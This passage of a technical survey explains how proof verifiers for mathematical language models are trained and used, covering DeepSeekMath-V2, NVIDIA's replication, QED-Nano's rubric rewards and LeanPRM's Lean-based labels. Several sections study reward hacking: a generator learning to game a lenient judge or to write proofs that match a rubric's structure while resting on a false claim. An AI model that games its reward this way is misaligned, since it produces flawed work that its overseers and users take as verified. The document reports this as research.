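For the hardest problems, the final model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. The model writes one revised proof for every pair, so each round produces 512 new proofs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every revision also gets 64 checks, 16 rounds require more than half a million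 analyses.

A proof must pass all 64 checks, so the verifier must very rarely report faults in correct proofs. If it wrongly reports a fault in 1% of its checks, at random, a correct proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. At a 5% error rate, it passes less than 4% of the time. A verifier without meta-verification might still be accurate enough to supply a training reward, but it would be hard to use in a search with this stopping rule.

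### Who judged the results

DeepSeek reports some results that experts graded and others that come from its own verifier.

| Test | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | Experts | 73.8%, with 4 of 6 problems solved and partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points, with 11 of 12 problems fully solved |
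| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five topics |
| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 Shortlist | DeepSeek's verifier | Average proof score rises as the model revises its work |

The expert-graded results are the most reliable. The best human score on that Putnam was 90. Both olympiad results reached the gold-medal standard, although the model was not an official entrant in any of these competitions. Experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. The model beat Google DeepMind's 2025 gold-medal system on the basic half and came close to it on the advanced half.

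The in-house comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to raise this verifier's scores and its competitors had not. The Shortlist test has a related problem. Shao and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each problem, with up to eight versions of each proof, and found that the proofs the generator marked highest also did best with the verifier. But the generator learned to mark its own work from this verifier, so the result shows that the generator predicts the verifier's scores well without showing that either of them is right.

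The most useful evidence about the verifier comes from the competition problems. The proofs for fully solved problems all passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator usually identified the genuine faults in its own proofs. But there were only 24 problems, and Shao and colleagues don't say how many wrong proofs passed every check.

### Successors in 2026

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model whose training included the dataset and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that it scored 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025 and 102 of 126 on CMO 2025. DeepSeek's next major model extended self-grading beyond mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the generator itself, which judges responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves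 the generator's judging alongside its other skills. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations.

Other teams have reused parts of the method. QED-Nano, a much smaller model, was trained on proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 generated. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used the generate, verify and revise search with a 30-billion-parameter model, starting from 128 proofs and checking each one 64 times.

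*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), also from NVIDIA, is the closest to a full replication. The team trained two specialists from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. One learned by reinforcement learning with DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, on 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one to three of four attempts. The other learned by imitating about 415,000 proofs, revisions, verifications and meta-verifications. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, wrote the initial proofs.

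On 30 development problems worth 210 points, the original model scored 162 when it did all the writing, checking and revising, and the specialist trained by reinforcement learning scored 180. A jury of three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) graded the proofs, so the gain doesn't depend on scores from the verifier used in the search. This is good evidence from outside DeepSeek that the reward works, although it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better proof writing and how much from better checking.

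Moshkov and colleagues left the self-assessment reward out of DeepSeek's formula, changing its weight from 0.24 to 0 and setting the weight on the proof to 1. They do not report a run that kept this reward, so it is unclear how much it contributes. The training texts for the specialist that learned by imitation did include self-assessments.

An official entry to IMO 2026 used all three models together. For each problem, the models wrote 384 proofs in the first round, and each of the two specialists checked every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 checks. The competition's graders awarded the entry 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

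### What repeated checks can and cannot catch

DeepSeek's search and its automatic labels both depend on repeated checks eventually catching a flaw that a single check misses. If each check catches a certain flaw with probability $q$, and the checks are independent, then $N$ checks all miss it with probability $(1-q)^N$. If a verifier catches the flaw only 20% of the time, the chance that 64 checks all miss it is $0.8^{64}$, or less than one in a million.

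The calculation changes if some flaws are invisible to the model. Let $b$ be the share of flaws that it never catches, perhaps because it believes a false lemma or always overlooks the same kind of missing case. The overall miss rate is then

$$b + (1-b)(1-q)^N.$$

The table compares a verifier that catches each flaw 20% of the time with one that never catches 5% of flaws and catches each of the rest 20% of the time.

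| Checks | Miss rate with no invisible flaws | Miss rate with 5% invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 8 | 17% | 21% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 64 | Under 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The two verifiers are nearly indistinguishable with one check. With 64 checks, one is nearly perfect, while the other misses one flawed proof in twenty, and more checks would not lower that rate.

The effect of a 5% miss rate depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the verifier passes every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. If half of a model's proofs of an easy theorem are correct, the wrong proofs that pass make up 2.5% of the total, so about 95% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only one proof in a hundred is correct, as might happen with a hard theorem, the wrong proofs that pass make up almost 5% of the total, against 1% for the correct ones, so only about 17% of the accepted proofs are correct.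 Revision could make this worse, because it removes the faults that the verifier reports and leaves the ones it misses.

### How far the errors are shared

Several of the later projects measured the effect of repeating a check, and found that it helps much less than it would if the errors were independent. Kong and colleagues' best single verifier accepted 23% of wrong proofs. Requiring a proof to pass all eight of eight checks lowered that to 15%, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen to less than one in 100,000. By this rough estimate, the model would almost never catch about two thirds of the wrong proofs that a single check missed.

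The verifier repeated its mistakes about correct proofs just as consistently. A single check accepted 81.4% of these proofs. If the checks were independent, only about 19% would pass all eight, but 79.4% did, so the verifier was mostly rejecting the same correct proofs each time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a test with 21 proofs. Over three trials, the standard checking methods repeatedly approved some invalid proofs and raised the same groundless objections to some valid ones.

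Averaging gradings, like requiring them to be unanimous, does not remove a bias they share. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 team had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench 64 times. The mean score was 73.8, whereas human graders had given 61.9. Averaging 64 gradings removes most of the random error, so nearly all of the 12-point gap is a consistent bias towards leniency. The grader had also trained on DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward, which may have made it more lenient towards these proofs. When the team gave zero to any proof with even one zero among its gradings, the score fell to 57.7, much closer to the human figure. The rule is sensible, but the team chose it after seeing the human scores.

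Moshkov and colleagues tested whether checks by differently trained models would help. They audited 300 proofs from their development problems, again treating the outside jury's grades as correct. Each panel below accepts a proof only if it gets full marks on every check.

| Panel | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist, 8 checks | 12.4% | 64.2% |
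| Imitation specialist, 8 checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Original model and imitation specialist, 16 checks | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Both specialists, 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three models, 24 checks | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The imitation specialist accepted eight wrong proofs. The other specialist rejected six of them, while the original model rejected two. If the original model's mistakes had been independent of the imitation specialist's, it would have rejected five or six. So a second checker helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first checker's.

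These panels also reject most of the correct proofs, but this harms the search less than it might seem, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision and can still be submitted at the end. Accepting a wrong proof does more harm because it stops the search. Relaxing the rule to 14 passes out of 16 raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from 1.1% to 17%.

The panel of both specialists accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One of the other two lost a point for a minor formality. The last relied on a symmetry that does not hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. The three Nemotron models had given it full marks in all 24 checks. The outside jury gave it 0, so at least one model could detect the flaw. The audit would count a flawed proof as correct if the jury also missed the flaw, so the true error rates could be higher.

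The official IMO grades point to such errors. During the contest, the system's own verifier estimated its total at about 32 points, and the outside jury later gave roughly the same estimate. The official total was 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification. Both estimates were too high on the two unsolved problems, but only by about two points across both problems, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. The Nemotron audit and the 64 gradings are stronger evidence for it.

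### What automatic labelling does to a blind spot

An undetected flaw in a proof leads to one wrong answer in a search, but in DeepSeek's automatic labelling it leads to a wrong training example. If every analysis finds the flawed proof sound, the proof is labelled 1, and the verifier then receives full reward for approving it and less for objecting to it.

A flawed proof can also get a label of 1 when its flaw is merely hard for the verifier to see. Suppose the system runs 64 analyses, needs two valid ones to label a proof as flawed, and has a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes. DeepSeek's real settings may differ. If the verifier catches a flaw 20% of the time, the proof will almost always get the right label, and training will make the verifier better at catching that flaw. If the verifier catches it only 1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that all 64 analyses miss it and the proof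 gets a label of 1. There is a 34% chance that exactly one analysis finds it, in which case DeepSeek would discard the proof or pass it to an expert. The process labels the proof as flawed in only the remaining 13% of cases. The break-even detection rate is a little under 2%. Below that, wrong labels outnumber correct ones, and training tends to remove whatever ability the verifier had to catch the flaw.

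A real meta-verifier can also dismiss a genuine fault as invented, particularly if it relies on the same false assumption as the analyses that missed the fault. By the last rounds, DeepSeek's verifier could both assess proofs and check those assessments, so its errors in the two tasks were probably related. The labels can also carry blind spots from one developer's models to another's. NVIDIA's imitation specialist learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs, and its reinforcement-learning specialist trained on problems that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale helped select.

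Automatic labelling did not necessarily make DeepSeek's verifier worse overall. Practice on visible flaws may teach it habits, such as checking that a list of cases is complete, that also help it find hidden flaws. The original expert scores also gave the verifier a sound start, and the competition results came after two rounds without human labels. But those results measure only the finished system, which Shao and colleagues don't compare with one that kept human graders to the end.

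Experts would need to grade a random sample of the proofs that the system had labelled 1. Sending them only the uncertain proofs would miss those with flaws the system can't see, because it would be certain about them. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one of the mislabelled proofs more than 99% of the time. Models from other developers could do some of this work more cheaply. The outside jury would have caught the proof with the false symmetry, for example, but if NVIDIA had put it through DeepSeek's labelling process using only its own three models, those 24 full marks would have made it a training example of a correct proof.

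## How QED-Nano learned from proofs graded against rubrics

DeepSeek's verifier judges a proof without a reference solution. Competition examiners have an easier job because they have a solution and a marking scheme that lists the points for each step. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, gave a language model this kind of help and used its grades to train a small model to write proofs.

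The LM Provers Team, from Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, Hugging Face and Project Numina, published QED-Nano, its training problems and its code in April 2026. The model has 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. Its judge during training was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that the team used without training it to grade. The ground truth comes from published solutions, which the marking schemes are based on.

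### A marking scheme for each problem

The team collected about 5,000 olympiad-style problems with solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forums and official competition papers. It removed easy problems and used a small model to filter out problems whose solutions had large gaps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a marking scheme for each problem, worth up to seven points, as at the IMO.

The procedure comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), which gave a model each problem with its reference solutions and asked it for a grading scheme. The scheme had to list the conditions under which a proof gains or loses points, and trivial remarks that should earn nothing. The study's experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. In training, a bad scheme would distort the reward for every attempt at its problem.

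One of QED-Nano's training problems fixes a positive whole number $c$ and defines a sequence by $a_1 = 1$ and $a_{n+1} = d(a_n) + c$, where $d(m)$ is the number of divisors of $m$. If $c = 2$, the sequence starts with 1, 3 and then alternates between 4 and 5. The task is to prove that the sequence becomes periodic for every $c$. Gemini's scheme, slightly condensed, awards points as follows.

| Step | Points |
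|---|---|
| State or prove a bound on the number of divisors, such as $d(m) \le m/2 + 1$ | 1 |
| Combine it with the definition to get $a_{n+1} \le a_n/2 + C$ for some constant $C$ | 2 |
| Conclude that the sequence is bounded | 2 |
| Observe that some value must therefore repeat | 1 |
| Observe that each term determines the next, so everything after the repeated value repeats too | 1 |

The scheme also gives no points for claiming that the sequence is bounded simply because $d(n) < n$, or for assuming without proof that it is bounded and concluding that it is periodic. A proof that establishes boundedness but never explains why a value must repeat can earn at most 5 points. A proof that relies on $d(n) \le \sqrt{n}$ for all $n$, which is false for small $n$, loses a point.

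Suppose an attempt starts from the fact that no divisor of $m$ except $m$ itself exceeds $m/2$, so $d(m) \le m/2 + 1$ and $a_{n+1} \le a_n/2 + 1 + c$. If $a_n$ is at most $2c + 2$, then so is $a_{n+1}$. The first term is 1, so every term is at most $2c + 2$. The attempt then ends with "and hence the sequence is periodic". It scores 5, with 1 + 2 + 2 points for the first three steps and none for the last two, because it doesn't prove that the bounded sequence is periodic.

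A second attempt uses the fact that any number $n$ above 2 has fewer than $n$ divisors to conclude that the terms can't keep growing, so the sequence must be bounded and therefore periodic. The attempt reads smoothly and its conclusion is right, but it scores 0. The inequality $d(n) < n$ gives only $a_{n+1} < a_n + c$, which would allow the terms to grow forever. The scheme already describes this mistake, so the judge only has to recognise it instead of finding the gap unaided.

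Partial marks also let GRPO distinguish between attempts that all fall short of full marks. If four attempts score 0, 0, 5 and 5 out of seven, pass-or-fail grading would fail them all, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With partial marks, the two better attempts get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

### Why a modest judge can do the work

Grading a proof is hard largely because the grader must understand the problem well enough to know which steps matter and which tempting shortcuts fail. The people who wrote the solution, and then Gemini, did that work once, before training, and the judge reuses it for every attempt. This saves a lot of computing power, because each batch in QED-Nano's training contained 1,024 attempts.

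Ma and colleagues measured how much a grading scheme helps. They built ProofBench, a dataset in which experts graded 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. They then compared several models' grades with the experts'. The table gives the average error in points out of seven.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
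| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme was more accurate than o3 without one. With no help, DeepSeek-R1 overrated the proofs by 2.6 points on average, and the scheme cut this to 0.4. Giving it only the reference solution barely helped, perhaps because a judge still has to work out how much of that solution a different-looking proof has achieved. GPT-4o, however, was less accurate with a scheme than o3 was with no help.

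These figures probably make the schemes look slightly better than they are, because the experts had used the same ones. When o3 graded with a newly generated scheme for each problem, its grades differed more from the experts'.

Their best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both the grading scheme and the reference solution and combines five gradings. In a best-of-16 test on 29 problems, the proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62, while picking with a version of o3 that could only label proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the scheme's structure but relied on a false central claim. A generator could learn to write such proofs during training.

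To choose QED-Nano's judge, Qu and colleagues compared models by how they scored different attempts at the same problem. If a judge is two points too generous to every attempt, GRPO is unaffected, because it subtracts the group's average. The team therefore subtracted the averages before comparing scores:

$$\text{error} = \text{average of } \big|(r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i) - (r^*_{ij} - \bar{r}^*_i)\big|.$$

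Here $r_{ij}$ is the judge's score for attempt $j$ at problem $i$, $r^*_{ij}$ is the reference score, and the bars mark averages over all attempts at that problem. On 60 training problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference, the error was 1.19 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.16 for GPT-OSS-120B at the same reasoning setting. The team chose the smaller model because it was much cheaper and faster. Also showing it a reference solution raised its error slightly, to 1.26.

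Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that on medical and science rubrics the smaller model agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 90–91% of criteria, and the larger one on 92%. The comparison shows that the bigger judge would have added little, but it doesn't show that either is reliable, since an average error of 1.2 points out of seven is still substantial for proofs. On 438 solutions with human grades, GPT-OSS-20B's error was about the same, at 1.21 points, with the strictest wording of its instructions.

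### How much came from the grading

QED-Nano learned to write proofs first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a judge. The team had DeepSeekMath-V2 write about 7,500 proofs and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to imitate them. Training on one correct proof for each of 4,300 problems worked better than training on all 7,500, so the team began reinforcement learning with the model trained on the smaller set.

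Imitation often led the model to copy the look of a long proof without the substance and to repeat itself for hundreds of thousands of tokens. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of its attempts ran past the length limit.

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 attempts per problem. The team left out problems that the original model already did well on or never solved. It also trained the model to work in stages, summarizing its progress after each stage and carrying the summary into the next. The table gives average percentage scores. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof benchmarks, and IMO-AnswerBench contains problems with checkable final answers.

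| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with a test-time procedure | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, the training judge | 38.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
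| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Before the test-time procedure, nearly all of QED-Nano's improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2. The rubric rewards added half a point on that benchmark and almost 12 points on ProofBench. The same procedure produced the grading schemes for ProofBench and for training, so some of the ProofBench gain may reflect a better fit to this style of grading.

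The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on a marking scheme and the team hadn't trained the model on answer-only questions. But part of the gain may come from the model learning to stop rambling and finish its answers, which would improve its score on almost any test.

QED-Nano also scored higher than its judge on all three benchmarks, although the lead on IMO-ProofBench is too small to be meaningful. Apparently, a model can learn to write better proofs than its judge can, if the judge grades with a marking scheme.

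At test time, QED-Nano uses Recursive Self-Aggregation. It writes a pool of proofs, then repeatedly replaces the pool with new proofs that each merge several randomly chosen old ones. It then compares the final proofs in pairs until one is left. This uses about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. DeepSeek's search method did nearly as well on IMO-ProofBench (54.0%) with 17 times as many tokens as a single attempt. Neither method gives the model a marking scheme.

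Smaller versions may not be worth running. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tried a simpler merging procedure with the released model on 300 of its training problems, again graded by GPT-OSS-20B using the rubrics. Five to seven calls to the model gave no clear gain over a single attempt, but 40 calls gave a clear one.

### What the manual inspection covered

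A team member with long experience of grading model-written proofs examined solutions to 14 problems, which QED-Nano produced both alone and with DeepSeek's search. The evaluator found no clear evidence that the model was exploiting the Gemini 3 Pro grader. The evaluator and Gemini agreed on most problems, and where they differed, Gemini's scores were usually a little too high. In one case, Gemini gave 6 points to a proof that the evaluator thought was worth 4 because the proof missed some of the valid solutions.

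Gemini and the evaluator had one large disagreement, over a geometry problem from IMO 2025. Gemini gave full marks to a long coordinate calculation, and the evaluator gave it 0. The model that wrote it confused a quantity with its square, got another expression wrong, and skipped major steps, calling them "straightforward". Other models had tried similar calculations on this problem, so the team doesn't regard it as deliberate reward hacking.

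Some of the leniency came from the grading schemes, so a grader could apply a scheme faithfully and still be too lenient. For the last problem of IMO 2025, the scheme gave a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which the evaluator considered far too trivial to deserve one.

The inspection suggests that the benchmark scores are roughly right, if slightly high. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because it checked Gemini's grades, while QED-Nano's rewards came from GPT-OSS-20B. The model could have learned tricks that raised its rewards without improving its proofs, and the inspection would have missed any that didn't also work on Gemini. The inspection was also small, and the evaluator trusted the automated grade on one long geometry solution.

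A direct test would grade the same proofs with the training judge and with independent graders at several points during training. Mahmoud and colleagues made this kind of comparison in medicine and science and found that a weak judge's scores rose much further than a stronger panel's. An earlier QED-Nano run without the imitation stage offers some indirect reassurance, because the benchmark scores Gemini assigned rose along with the training reward. But Gemini wasn't fully independent, since it had also written the grading schemes used in training and supplied the reference grades used to choose the judge.

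### Rubrics for medicine and fiction

Marking schemes are one kind of rubric, and developers now use rubrics as rewards in many subjects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) surveys these uses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied rubric rewards to medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They point out that RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer matches the key.

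One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric gives the most weight to applying the formula and to recommending about 150, and slightly less to explaining why the first dose is only partial. A judge can check all this without knowing how to treat acidosis, just as GPT-OSS-20B can grade a proof it couldn't have written.

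Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when its reward came from a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when the judge also had a rubric based on a reference answer. It scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written by a model that hadn't seen a reference answer, so using reference answers to write the rubrics accounted for about a third of the improvement.

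In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write fiction, which has no reference answers. The reward came from a frozen copy of the original model, which compared stories in pairs on one general criterion at a time, such as plot or character. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion, which then counted for half of the reward. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time.

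The same method worked in medicine. With 13 general criteria, it raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, while question-specific rubrics raised it by 13.5%. A fixed general rubric without the gradual schedule raised it by only 8.3%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that generic rubrics do worse than question-specific ones. General criteria, like the ones Kimi K2 uses, can therefore compete with question-specific rubrics if developers introduce them gradually.

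General criteria would help much less with proofs. "Every step follows from the previous ones" is a good criterion, but checking it amounts to grading the whole proof, so a modest judge would still be grading without help. QED-Nano's grading schemes are useful because they contain so much of the solution.

An open problem has no known solution to base a marking scheme on. Gemini could write a scheme for a likely approach, but if that approach fails, the scheme would award points for steps that don't lead to a proof. A correct proof by another route might match few of its checkpoints. The judge's instructions require equal credit for valid alternatives, but the judge must then decide whether an alternative is valid without the scheme's help. The method can therefore train a model on solved problems, and the model can then attempt open ones, but the marking schemes can't establish whether those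 attempts are correct.

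## How LeanPRM turned formal proof checks into training labels

DeepSeek took its first labels from mathematicians, and QED-Nano's marking schemes came from published solutions. The proof assistant Lean can provide labels without either, since it can check a formal proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Lean can't check proofs written in prose, so in *LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues had a model write each proof in prose and in Lean at the same time, step by step. Lean checked each formal step, and the result became the label for the matching sentence. They then trained the verifier on only the prose and the labels.

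*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) also used formal tools to label reasoning steps, before LeanPRM did. It trained verifiers on formal reasoning problems and relied on the skill transferring to ordinary language, which happened to some extent. LeanPRM depends less on this transfer because its training texts are in prose.

### From a blind attempt to a labelled proof

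The researchers started with about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, mostly from two public collections. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof attempt as numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean line that carries it out. The researchers instructed the model to make each sentence describe exactly what its line does, and to make the sentences read together as a complete proof.

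The model had one try and never saw Lean's output. The researchers wanted to collect its mistakes, and with feedback it would have repaired them or given up. They also never asked for errors, unlike OpenAI, which had contractors plant bugs for CriticGPT, so the wrong steps are ones a capable model wrote while trying to succeed.

The researchers then compiled the formal proof in Lean, and the first error identified a single step. A second model call used the error message to classify the fault as mathematical or limited to the Lean code. If only the code was wrong, the model could patch it once without changing the mathematics, and the researchers kept the patched proof only if it compiled. They discarded attempts whose prose and Lean code gave different arguments.

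In one attempt, the task is to prove that $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$ whenever $d$ divides $n$. The third step uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$. The mathematics is sound, but Lean stops there because the line refers to the library's version of this fact in a form that the library doesn't accept. In another attempt, the task is to find, for every bound $N$, a number $n$ greater than $N$ that divides the sum of the $k$th powers of its divisors. The attempt uses $n = 1$, so the fourth step has to show that 1 is greater than every $N$, which is mathematically false.

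LeanPRM labels the steps before the first failure "correct" and the failing step and all later ones "incorrect". In the second example, this makes the fifth step incorrect as well, even though it only states that 1 divides 1. The labels therefore show where a proof first fails but very little about the steps after that. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use the same rule to reward models that write formal proofs, on the grounds that everything after an error builds on an invalid start. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instead instructs the verifier to skip steps that rely on the error but still check independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases.

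The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps and no human annotation. Most of the correct proofs come from one collection, and 93% of the incorrect ones come from the other. The researchers had selected the second collection's problems for difficulty, so a verifier could have done well by recognising the kind of problem, a shortcut similar to the one Shi and Jin found. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer kind of proof within each collection until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common.

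LeanPRM also removed incorrect proofs whose failing step contains an admission of error, such as "does not follow". This filter removed 2.3% of the incorrect proofs from the blind procedure, compared with 55.2% of those from an earlier procedure. The filter missed the attempt with $n = 1$, which describes its fourth step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". A verifier can learn to spot such a remark without checking any mathematics.

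### What the verifier earns for each label

The verifier reads the theorem and the numbered sentences, reasons in writing, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Let $R_c$ be the share of truly correct steps that it labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of truly incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof with an error, its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the verdict is right}].$$

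If the first step is wrong, there are no correct steps, so $R_c$ is set to 1. A verdict that contradicts the step labels scores zero.

One six-step proof in the dataset goes wrong at step 5, which asserts without justification that two elements of a group commute. Steps 5 and 6 are therefore incorrect. The verifier's reward depends on which steps it flags.

| Steps flagged | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Reward |
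|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Multiplying $R_c$ by $R_i$ means that a verifier gets no reward for its labels if it gives every step the same one. On a correct proof, the verifier gets either the full reward or 0, because flagging even one step as wrong also makes its overall verdict wrong.

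Most of the reward depends on locating the error, so a verifier that guesses receives less reward than it would if only the verdict counted. But unlike DeepSeek's method, which uses a meta-verifier, this one does not check the verifier's reasons.

### The comparison with human labels

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeanPRM for 500 updates. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, which is described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's labellers read model-written solutions to MATH problems and stopped at the first bad step. They knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution. Most of the solutions they saw were wrong ones that the current verifier had rated highly, since these revealed the most about its mistakes. The labellers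 produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 held-out proofs, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench scores average the accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones, so random guessing would score 50. ProcessBench covers grade-school to olympiad problems, and its score combines how well a verifier locates errors and how well it recognises correct solutions. PRMBench measures how often a verifier locates the first error in solutions with planted errors.

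| Training of Qwen3-4B | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Judging, PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Judging, LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench favours the LeanPRM verifier, because its proofs come from the same process and the same Claude models as the training data. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, since people graded both. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators spend more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. The LeanPRM verifier beat the PRM800K verifier by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and by 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench.

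The improvement over the untrained model on Hard2Verify looks larger, but part of it probably comes from better formatting. The test counts answers in the wrong format as errors, and the untrained model scored 37.1, well below a coin toss. Either kind of judge training would fix the formatting errors.

The comparison doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones, because the advantage may come from training on proofs. LeanPRM consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists mostly of solutions with short final answers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that they didn't train on the same proofs with labels from a language model. That experiment would show how much Lean contributes.

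The gain also looks smaller when the verifier has to choose among several proofs. The researchers gave it 16 attempts at each of 30 olympiad problems and had it pick one that it accepted. It picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier. The researchers suggest that such verifiers could supply rewards for training generators, but they haven't tested this, so their results don't show how well the verifier would work if a generator learned to exploit it.

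On ProcessBench, where many of the solutions resemble its training data, the PRM800K verifier was 8.1 points ahead. LeanPRM also marks any step that lacks justification as wrong, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the missing justification affects whether the solution is valid. A LeanPRM verifier should therefore tend to object too early. Early objections rose from 158 to 236 and then 379 in a longer training run, which fits this explanation. But the training data also changed partway through, and nobody has checked whether the early objections were reasonable.

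### Whether learning to solve teaches a model to judge

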